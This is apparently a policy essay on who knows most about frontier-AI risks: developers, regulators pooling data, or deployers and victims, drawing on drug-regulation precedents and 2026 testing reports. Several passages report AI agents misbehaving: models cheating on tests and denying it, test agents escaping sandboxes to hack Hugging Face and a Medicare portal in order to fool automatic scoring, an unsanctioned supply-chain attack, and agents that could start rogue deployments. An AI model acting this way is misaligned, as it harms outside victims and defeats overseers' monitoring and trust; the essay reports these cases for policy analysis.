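Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argues in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that courts are not equipped to handle AI liability. He warns that judges without deep technical expertise could shape AI development in unintended ways, and that state officials may lack the knowledge to enforce new liability laws.

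Weil agrees that governments have limited expertise and takes this as a reason to prefer liability, since developers would choose the precautions themselves. This is a good answer for strict liability, because a judge who cannot tell a good safety test from a bad one can still establish that an AI agent emptied a bank account. It is weaker for negligence, where somebody has to explain to the court what a careful developer would have done. Both sides can call experts, but Ramakrishnan warns that victims may struggle to find any. Many specialists outside the companies used to work for them, may still own their shares, or depend on them for access to models.

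A more serious objection is that a developer's private knowledge does not help a victim who has to prove a case. Cen and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in which people need evidence to justify a request for access but cannot get the evidence without access. They call the result the "privatization of proof". They examined 24 criminal proceedings in which the parties disputed access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21.

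In one case where a court did grant access, the defence could point to flaws in a similar program called FST. An audit of FST's code had revealed a design choice that was not apparent from its documentation and that later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The auditors had seen the code only because of a court order in an earlier case.

People harmed by AI face a similar problem in proving cause, which both negligence and strict liability require. If a criminal attacks a company with a model that anyone can download, the company may be unable to show which model the criminal used. If the model ran on the developer's own computers, the proof may be in the developer's logs. Under negligence, the victim must also show that the carelessness itself caused the harm. Skipping a test, for example, isn't enough if the test would not have prevented the accident. Weil sees this as a reason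 to prefer strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when carelessness is clear and proof is unusually difficult, as they did for people with cancers caused by asbestos.

There are partial remedies. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another, so a court might protect a model's internal workings but order the developer to provide logs and supervised testing. Courts can also order companies to preserve evidence, as one did in 2025 when it told OpenAI to keep its output logs in a copyright case. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would remove the need to prove carelessness in some cases. The developer would pay if an AI system did something that would be a legal wrong for a person, and neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. The victim would still have to identify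 the system.

These problems of proof weaken the view because they reduce *q*, the probability that a developer has to pay. In the numerical example based on Shavell's model, private knowledge loses its advantage once parties act on less than about 60 per cent of the true harm. The advantage would therefore disappear if fewer than about six in ten victims could prove their cases, even if developers knew their risks perfectly and could pay in full. By making cases harder to prove, the secrecy that makes developers the best informed party can also remove their incentive to use what they know.

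### What must be true for the view to hold

The view depends on developers understanding their own models well, judging the evidence without commercial bias, and continuing to test when the results might help someone sue them. Their models must also differ enough in how dangerous they are for private knowledge to matter much. Ramakrishnan accepts that society depends heavily on developers to understand the risks, but still concludes that ex ante regulation is urgently needed, partly because he doubts that liability will make developers investigate properly.

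The law must also impose the right kind of liability. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only kind that clearly applies to AI developers now. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, which both carry strict liability. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would extend strict liability to AI, since they have generally refused to apply it to companies that sell dangerous things for others to use. The stricter parts of product liability law cover only products that a company sells or distributes, so they leave out internal deployment, where the developer's knowledge advantage is greatest.

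Finally, the danger must be one for which a court would award damages. Weil himself excludes election interference and harm that spreads through competition. For example, if one company publishes a powerful model and a rival responds by releasing its own too soon, a court would not make the first company pay for the rival's accident. The first company may have foreseen this better than anyone, but liability would give it no reason to hold back.

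## The view that regulators can know more by comparing companies

The second view holds that although each company is the best source on its own product, a regulator with evidence from all of them can learn things that none could learn alone. For example, a developer may be unable to tell whether a fault in its model is unusual, because it would have to look for the same fault in its rivals' models, and rivals do not show each other their unreleased models or their records of failures. The extension of Shavell's model assumes that the regulator knows the common risk, *h₂*. A real regulator could learn it mainly through pooling, which means combining data from several companies.

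### What pooling adds

Suppose that a certain harm strikes 1 in every 3,000 uses of any company's model. If the uses are independent, the probability of seeing no case in *n* uses is

*(1 − 1/3,000)ⁿ*

A company that has examined 1,000 uses has about a 72 per cent chance of missing the harm. Ten such companies have examined 10,000 uses between them, and the chance that none of those uses shows the harm is only about 4 per cent.

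The ten companies hold those 10,000 uses whether or not anyone combines them, so at least one company very probably has a case in its files. But a lone case is easy to dismiss as a glitch or a user's mistake. If it takes two cases to start an investigation, combining the records makes a large difference:

| Who looks | Chance that nobody sees a case | Chance that somebody sees two or more |
|---|---|---|
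| One company | 72% | 4% |
| Ten companies, each looking only at its own records | 4% | 37% |
| One regulator with all ten sets of records | 4% | 85% |

Pooling companies' records also makes an absence of harm more informative. A company that has seen no harm in 1,000 uses can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate of harm is below about 1 in 330. A regulator that sees no harm in 10,000 pooled uses can be equally confident that the rate is below about 1 in 3,300.

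These figures hold only if the companies' models share the risk. If only one company's model has the fault, the 9,000 uses from the other nine can't reveal it, and the chance of missing it goes back up to 72 per cent. The pooled data could even mislead regulators by suggesting a rate of about 1 in 30,000 when one company's customers face ten times that rate.

The companies must also record the harm in the same way. If some log it as a software error and others as misuse, only a third of the cases might appear under the heading the regulator searches. The regulator would then have a 33 per cent chance of missing the harm entirely in the pool of 10,000 uses.

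Finally, pooling works only if the companies report what they have. If five of the ten, at random, don't report, the chance of a miss rises from 4 to 19 per cent. The damage is greater when companies withhold cases selectively. If every company that finds a case leaves it out, a pool of any size will show no harm, and the regulator may take this as evidence of safety.

### The precedent of drug approval

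Medicine is the main precedent, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new drugs, receives trial data from many competing manufacturers. In 2004 it used those data to find out whether antidepressants made some young patients suicidal. *Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications* describes the FDA's combined analysis of 24 short trials of nine drugs, with over 4,400 patients. No patients died by suicide, but about 4 per cent of those on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 per cent of those on a placebo.

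The trials averaged fewer than 200 patients each. If half the patients took the placebo, a typical trial would have had about four such patients in the drug group and two in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. Only one of the 24 trials showed a statistically significant increase on its own, and that trial was not part of any company's research programme. A manufacturer that examined its own trials honestly would have had little reason to blame its drug.

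The FDA had already issued two public advisories and held an expert meeting before it finished the pooled analysis, so the suspicion did not come from pooling. The analysis measured the risk, and the agency then treated that risk as common to all antidepressants. It ordered a boxed warning for the whole class, listing 32 brand names, although the trials had covered only nine drugs. If some of the other drugs were safer, the warning was wrong about them, just as Shavell's uniform standard is wrong for the safer parties.

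The FDA can also see studies that companies have not published. Turner and colleagues' *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compared the agency's files on 74 studies of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with the journal publications. The FDA considered 38 of the studies positive, and journals had published 37 of those. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result, and only 3 were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. In the journals, 94 per cent of the trials appeared to have succeeded, compared with 51 per cent in the FDA's files. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the full data.

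Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies or the journals were responsible for the bias. Either way, a doctor, a rival company or a court that pooled the published studies would have had a large and badly biased collection. The FDA did not have this problem because it had the legal power to demand the data. As Begley explains in *Antidepressants beware the file drawer effect*, a manufacturer that wants approval has to submit all its studies of a drug's safety and efficacy, but no similar law required anyone to publish them.

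Frontier AI lacks most of what made this possible. A pill's chemical composition stays the same in every trial and for years afterwards, so regulators can pool old and new results. AI developers replace their models within months, and a deployer can change a model's behaviour by giving it new tools or instructions. By the time a regulator has collected records of 10,000 uses, many of them may concern a model that few people still use.

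Drug trials also follow a standard form, with a fixed dose, a defined outcome and a placebo group, whereas a model's score depends heavily on how the tester ran the test. Britain's AISI has shown that raising the limit on the computing power an agent may use changes its measured ability and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve, so two developers' hacking scores are not directly comparable if they used different limits. There is also no placebo group for fraud committed with a chatbot's help, which makes it hard to tell how much of that fraud would have happened anyway.

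Drug companies must submit their trial results before they can sell a drug, while the British and American bodies that test frontier models rely on agreements with developers.

Pooling is also less necessary for AI than for drug trials because a developer can run its model another 9,000 times whenever it likes, while recruiting another 9,000 patients is slow and expensive. OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs when it found the Medicare breach, and at a rate of 1 in 3,000, a single billion would contain more than 300,000 cases. Large developers have plenty of observations but lack other companies' models to compare their own with. For AI, pooling is therefore most useful for separating common risk from firm-specific risk. It could also help detect harms in real use that seldom reach any one company's attention, just as reports of side effects help once a drug is on sale.

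### What the British and American governments test

The British government set up AISI in 2023, and within about two years the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems in fields including hacking, chemistry and biology. Developers take part voluntarily. AISI has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements allow the government to test models before and after public release, including in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more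 than 40 evaluations, some on the most advanced unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. No developer could expect this kind of access to a competitor's model.

In 2024 the two bodies jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In 2026 they examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and AISI reported that it was worse at hacking than the leading American closed models, which outsiders can use only through their developers.

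AISI's hacking tests show what regulators can learn by comparing developers. One test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Since both were Anthropic models, the jump could have come from something only Anthropic was doing.

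Then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's explanation is that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working independently. If so, any developer that makes its model better at programming may also make it better at breaking into computers. Neither company could have established this from its own model alone. A danger that comes with general progress, unlike a fault in one company's training, calls for a legal rule that covers every developer.

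AISI's tests for cheating, in which all five models tried to break the rules, also support this view. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models would not admit it when asked, so a developer that relied on questioning its own model could easily have missed the problem.

Comparison can also show how long a dangerous ability remains limited to companies that control access to it. AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A regulator needs this figure to judge how long safeguards on closed models can delay wider access to such abilities. The gap may be different for the newest abilities, because AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether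 open-weight models would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder test called Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network whose design had passed a security review and in which the testers had deliberately left no way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not describe the products the public uses.

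All three models were OpenAI's. The test measured how quickly they had improved, by a standard OpenAI had not designed, but it could not show whether other companies' models posed the same danger. AISI expects to test other companies' models in future. The experience with "The Last Ones" suggests that rivals will catch up, but a regulator that had to decide in December which companies a new rule should cover would have been guessing.

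### A pool run by a private body

Organisations outside government can also compare companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, obtained evidence from four competitors at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning text. They also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was going.

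METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected that to change substantially within months.

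METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public report. No company could veto the public report, but any of them could withdraw without explanation before approving the use of its information. METR pointed out redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor important to the assessment.

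METR therefore published mainly what the four companies had in common. In Shavell's terms, a regulator needs this kind of knowledge to set a uniform standard, but it doesn't help an insurer or a customer who wants to know which company is the most dangerous. An evaluator based inside one company can see more of that company but has nothing to compare it with.

Letting companies leave silently also weakens the pool, much as unpublished trials weakened the journals' picture of antidepressants. A company with alarming results has the most reason to withdraw, and a reader could not tell whether a fifth company had taken part and left. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability" and that future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure. It has since carried out a second exercise, which it dates to August to October 2026. METR accepts no payment for this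 work, though companies have given it free use of their models.

### Access, staff and secrecy

Companies can refuse to take part, which weakens all these arrangements. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Each refusal leaves a gap in the pooled results, and the missing model may be the one that differs from the rest. AISI still had some access. It published findings on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra three days after Kelly's article, and tested the model again for the December report. But a regulator cannot plan a comparison when its access depends on what each company chooses to allow.

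A defender of the view can reply that governments should make submission compulsory, as they do for drug trials. This is a good answer about what regulators could know, but anyone who gives it concedes that regulators may know much less without such a law.

A pool of data is also of little use if the people who run it can't analyse the data, or if others suspect that politicians influence what they find. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the American centre as "tiny", with no permanent leader, and says that it has stopped publishing its research. By November it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

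Pooling may need fewer people than closely supervising every company would. If the law made developers run the same tests and submit the results in the same form, as drug companies broadly do, a small office could compare them and save its own experts for results that looked wrong. Governments can also share the work, as the British and American bodies have done. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June that would write the American centre into law and authorise funding for it. Committee approval is an early step, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

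Developers could in principle pool their data without government involvement. Competition law makes this risky, because rivals that exchange confidential plans, or agree to delay a product, may be accused of restricting competition. A public body can avoid much of this problem by collecting data from each company separately and returning only combined results. Combining results protects confidentiality less when few companies contribute. If only two do, each can subtract its own figures from the total to learn the other's. Because there are so few frontier developers, a regulator might have to withhold some totals.

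Governments have their own reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. But governments also withhold information that seems less dangerous. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (10 September 2026) that the White House had still not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

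Regulators can do less with pooled knowledge if they keep it secret. The FDA's analysis was useful because the agency could order a warning that doctors and parents could read. In Shavell's model, a regulator that cannot pass on what it knows can still use it to set a standard. AISI and CAISI set no binding standards, so if they keep a finding about common risk secret, it may change precautions only at the companies they choose to tell. Publishing findings would also strengthen liability, since a developer could hardly claim in court that it didn't know about a danger a government had announced.

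### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI itself lost control of agents it was testing. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access for a hacking test, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a few runs, they went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI disclosed the incident in August and paused its riskiest tests. By 1 October it had tightened the controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, and was able to resume most of its work.

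The incident counts against the view in two ways. A body that collects the most capable models from several companies and runs them without safeguards concentrates the danger in one place. A regulator that knows more about models in general may also still fail to notice what one model is doing on the regulator's own computers.

Moving the tests back to the companies would not remove the danger, because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all had models break into outside systems during tests around the same time. A regulator could compare the results of the most dangerous tests without running them itself, just as the FDA pooled trials that others had conducted. For AI, the regulator would then rely more on the companies to test thoroughly and in the same way, which is what independent testing is meant to check.

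AISI's later work also shows why a tester with access to several companies' models can learn more from such an incident. In this case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, an attack on software that other people's systems depend on. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra behaved similarly in simulations, and more often than earlier OpenAI models, which gave AISI evidence of the behaviour in two competitors' models.

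## The view that deployers, users and victims see the harms

Developers and regulators both learn about models mainly by testing them. On the third view, tests leave out the facts that matter most, because how dangerous a model is depends on what people do with it. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that occasionally puts false statements into its summaries. This may hardly matter to someone who wants the gist of a film review, but it could harm someone about to sign a legal contract. The model is the same in both cases, so testing it more thoroughly would not reveal the difference. Deployers and users know what they use a model for, and victims know what happened to them.

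### One service, from developer to victim

Suppose a software firm sells a service that summarises job applications. The firm gets its summaries from a frontier model through an API, an interface that lets its software send requests to a model on another company's computers. A cloud company runs the model under an agreement with the developer. A recruiter at a warehouse uses the service to fill a job that requires a forklift licence. One applicant got her licence abroad, and the model's summary wrongly states that she has none. The recruiter rejects her without opening the application.

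Someone would need to know five things to understand this accident. The input is the application and the software firm's instructions to the model, and the output is the summary. The setting includes the recruiter's habit of relying on summaries. The consequence is that a qualified applicant does not get the job. The cause is whatever made the summary wrong, which could be a weakness in the model, a careless instruction or an illegible scan.

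| | Input | Output | Setting | Consequence | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Only if the cloud company shares it | Only if the cloud company shares it | No | No | Could test the model for the fault, if it heard of it |
| Cloud company | Handles it, but may not be free to read or keep it | As for the input | No | No | No |
| Software firm (deployer) | Yes | Yes | In part | Only if someone complains | Knows its own instructions, but not the model |
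| Recruiter (user) | Could open the application, but doesn't | Yes | Yes | Knows of the rejection, but not of the mistake | No |
| Applicant (third-party victim) | Only her own application | No | No | Yes | No |

The companies that run models handle millions of conversations but see few of the consequences. An applicant assessed with the help of a model learns the outcome but may not know that a model was involved.

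Developers may also not hear about a harm because the people affected don't know a model was involved, don't complain, or complain to a deployer that doesn't pass the complaint on. Suppose that 20 per cent of the people harmed learn that a model played a part, 30 per cent of those complain to the deployer, and deployers pass on half of the complaints. The developer then hears about only 3 per cent of the harms. If the model causes one such harm in every 3,000 uses, a million uses produce about 333 harms and 10 reports. If all the victims knew about the model and the other proportions stayed the same, the developer would receive 50 reports. Telling people that a model helped to make a decision could therefore let developers hear about many more harms. Piorkowski and colleagues mention that New York City already makes employers tell candidates when they use automated hiring tools.

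### What providers learn from their logs

A provider, meaning the developer or cloud company that runs a model for others, can sometimes see much more than this example suggests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas of harm, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. In one case, a group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage used the company's Claude models at every stage, from listing targets to sorting the stolen data. The group targeted more than 20 organisations. To reach hotel guests connected with Ukraine, it broke into the systems of companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic could see from the requests that a model had helped the attackers, which the guests could hardly have discovered.

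Victims may not even know they have been harmed. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, cite another case from the report, a domestic surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. People cannot report surveillance they do not know about. When a wrongdoer does much of the work through a hosted model, the model's provider may be the only outsider who knows about it.

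A developer's logs record what a user typed, which may differ from what happened. Hackers who had broken into an energy company claimed that they could control the electric car chargers in its customers' homes, and Anthropic reported this only as a claim. The logs can also point to the wrong person. In another case, criminals stole a company's AI access keys from its software suppliers and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In the logs, their requests would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

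The published cases also do not show how common misuse is. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and warns that they are not typical. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only the banned accounts for which it had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. Anthropic says it finds misuse partly through outside sources, including intelligence partners and public information, as well as through its own detection tools.

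Providers study ordinary use as well. The Decoder reports that Anthropic studied one million conversations from February 2026, using a system that does not reveal the content of any single conversation. The ten most common tasks accounted for 19 per cent of traffic on Claude's own website and apps, down from 24 per cent three months earlier. A developer that tested its model thoroughly on those ten tasks would have covered less than a fifth of this use.

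In its next report, in June, Anthropic (2026) said it had previously "lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside of user sessions". In April it had started surveying people about how AI was changing their work. The company needed a survey even though it had so many conversations on file, which supports the third view. But a survey of users would miss the applicant with the forklift licence, who never used the service.

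Contracts can further limit what a provider sees. Some businesses, such as banks and law firms, do not want another company to keep their confidential documents, and developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have offered them "zero data retention" terms. The provider may still screen requests automatically as they arrive, but it cannot search them months later. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records, so it could not have made a similar discovery about a customer whose records it had not kept.

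Privacy law has a similar effect. European law, for example, restricts how long a company may keep information about identifiable people and how the company may use it. A provider can reduce the problem by studying only totals, as Anthropic did, but then it can't see the individual conversation that went wrong. Tracing every harm would conflict with privacy because the provider would have to keep a detailed record of what millions of people had asked.

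Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer may see nothing of how it is used. Criminals can run such a model on their own computers to escape monitoring. Victims can also have good reasons to run one locally, as one did in July 2026.

### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on these models reached the internet from their isolated test environment on 8 July and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs an online library of AI models and datasets.

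Hugging Face noticed the attack within days because its own AI-assisted monitoring raised an alarm. It reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they used or who was running them. It reported the break-in to the police. Hugging Face's chief executive later said the agent's sophistication had made the company suspect a frontier developer, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

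Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, which were full of the attackers' commands. The providers had the requests but not their context, so their filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers, and none of the data left the company. The developer of GLM-5.2 therefore saw none of this work, and it would also have seen nothing if the attackers had been running the model on their own computers.

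OpenAI had received several warnings by then. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged activity that staff traced to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after a server failed, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. Staff took the server offline and tightened the controls, and hacking tests resumed two days later. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that the company's tests produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

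On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible. Another internal alarm on 19 July led to an investigation, and the next day staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that the agents had stored. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again and learned that it had already replaced two of these keys after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records. Each company held part of the evidence, but they had to compare their records to connect the attack to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July.

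It took longer to establish why the agents had done it. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes agents that tried to cheat on a test by finding the solutions online. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, reached a different conclusion (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI had given them transcripts from about 1,300 agents, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. The two organisations found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it into accepting those answers as honest. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face could not have learned their motive from its logs, which recorded what the agents did on its systems.

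Other victims have also been the first to make an incident public. One week after OpenAI's announcement, a second company confirmed that the agents had broken into a customer's system on its platform (Axios, *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). In a separate case, OpenAI confirmed an attack by its agents on a German wiki only after Reuters had written about it (Fortune, 2026). *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that the public has learned of recent incidents only through researchers, government testers, AI companies and the companies that agents broke into. Official reporting rules played little part, and California found that the Hugging Face breach fell below its reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

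### Services Australia never noticed

Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim, with a security team that understood AI agents and software that could detect them. Services Australia, by contrast, did not notice the breach of the Medicare portal. Information Age reports that the agent turned to the portal after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body. The agent deleted no data, so the portal would have looked the same afterward.

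According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI discovered the breach in August because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review earlier runs. Hugging Face's alarm in July therefore led indirectly to the discovery of an earlier victim on the other side of the world.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get in | 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
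| Victim detects the break-in | By 16 July | Not before OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI finds that its agents did it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public first hears of it | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 23 September, from the prime minister |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, when the break-in was already public. It told Australia four weeks after recording its finding and 84 days after the breach. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account. It accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Services Australia took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reported that the prime minister made the breach public eight days later, while he was in New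 York. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

The two cases support only a limited version of the third view. Victims are well placed to see a harm if it leaves evidence and they are watching for it. Otherwise, the developer may be the first to know, and victims then depend on the developer to tell them.

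### What reports of drug side effects can and cannot show

Medicine has long collected reports of harm from the people who see it. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 1,000, so regulators continue to gather reports after a drug goes on sale. In the United States, doctors, pharmacists and patients can voluntarily report a suspected reaction to the FDA or the manufacturer. Manufacturers must pass the reports they receive on to the FDA, normally within 15 days if a reaction is both serious and unexpected.

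Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to this system. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reports with other evidence of how many reactions occurred. In the median study, 94 per cent of reactions went unreported.

At that rate, 100 reactions produce about six reports. Six reports of the same rare illness can alert a regulator to an unsuspected danger, but they are a poor guide to how common the illness is. If a news story prompts twice as many doctors to report, the drug will appear to have become twice as dangerous. The reports also give little evidence of cause when patients were already ill or were taking several drugs, so regulators often need a separate study to establish whether the drug was responsible.

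Under-reporting is likely to be worse for AI than for drugs. Patients usually know which drug they took, and a pharmacist has a record of it, whereas the rejected applicant may know only that she did not get an interview. But each AI report could be more informative. If she complains and the software firm has kept its records, the firm can find the exact application and summary, and the developer can run the same request hundreds of times to see how often the mistake recurs. Doctors cannot test a patient's reaction to a drug this way. This advantage depends on firms keeping the records, and GovAI has proposed that the law specify which data developers must preserve.

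### Duties for deployers

If deployers know most about how a model can cause harm, that is an argument for making them liable for it. Shavell's formula for the value of private knowledge can be used to estimate what their knowledge could be worth. Suppose two deployers use the same model, and an accident would cause $10,000 of harm in one service and $1 million in the other. Someone who could not tell the two apart would choose precautions for the average harm, $505,000. With the accident probabilities from Shavell's example, knowing which service is which saves about $16 a party, compared with $1.50 when harm ranged from $10,000 to $100,000. The harm a general-purpose model could cause may well vary more than this between uses.

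The usual objection is that deployers cannot inspect or repair the model. Piorkowski and colleagues observe that companies that acquire a model often get no details of how its maker built it or tested it for risks. The software firm may know exactly how much a wrong summary would harm an applicant but not how often the model writes one. By the formula for errors of judgement, deployers that think accidents are a quarter as likely as they are lose about $16 each, which cancels the whole benefit of knowing how they use the model. Making deployers liable is therefore much more useful if developers also have to tell them how often a model fails, and at what kinds of task.

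Deployers control many precautions that need no access to the model's internals. The software firm could show the recruiter the page with the licence, or stop the service from declaring that an applicant lacks a qualification. It could also switch to a more reliable model, which would give developers a commercial reason to improve. That pressure is weaker when small customers have few developers to choose from and must accept their standard terms. A small deployer may also be unable to pay for a serious accident, which would weaken its incentive to prevent one.

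Another approach is to require deployers to report harms up the supply chain. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use AI systems for purposes it classes as high-risk, including recruitment, to monitor those systems and report serious incidents to the provider and to the authorities. In the forklift example, the warehouse would have this duty, and the provider would be the software firm that sells the service. The report could therefore fail to reach the developer unless the software firm had a reason or a duty to pass it on.

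Deployers may also hesitate to report an accident that could be their own fault. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that victims may never learn that AI was involved. A deployer that says nothing may therefore never face a claim. Liability alone could then discourage deployers from reporting, so a reporting duty would need its own penalty for failing to report.

Duties on deployers would not have helped Hugging Face or Services Australia, because OpenAI was the deployer in both cases and the missing information had to pass between organisations that were strangers to each other. Hugging Face had a server name and stolen keys but did not know whom to ask, while OpenAI's email to Australia went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. GovAI proposes more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it. A public body could also accept clues like Hugging Face's from victims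 and require developers to check them against their logs. In July, this would have allowed Hugging Face to ask every developer at once.

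## The view that no one knows enough yet

Developers, regulators and victims may each know things the others don't, yet together still know too little to say how dangerous a frontier model is. If so, a law that relies on the best-informed party is relying on a guess, and should first aim to produce evidence.

Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers, whose business is pricing risk, have recently tried to exclude AI liabilities from the policies they sell to companies. Leading scientists disagree about AI's dangers. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about them, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who have also won the Turing Award, think such fears are overblown. Weil treats such disagreement as a reason for strict liability. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, suggest instead that it should prompt governments to look for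 ways to produce evidence faster.

Some evidence about an AI system's risks can come only from its use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the only way to deal with AI's risks properly is to "ship product and learn". The model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* can be used to work out how much to release before learning more about the risks, and who should decide.

### A model of release and learning

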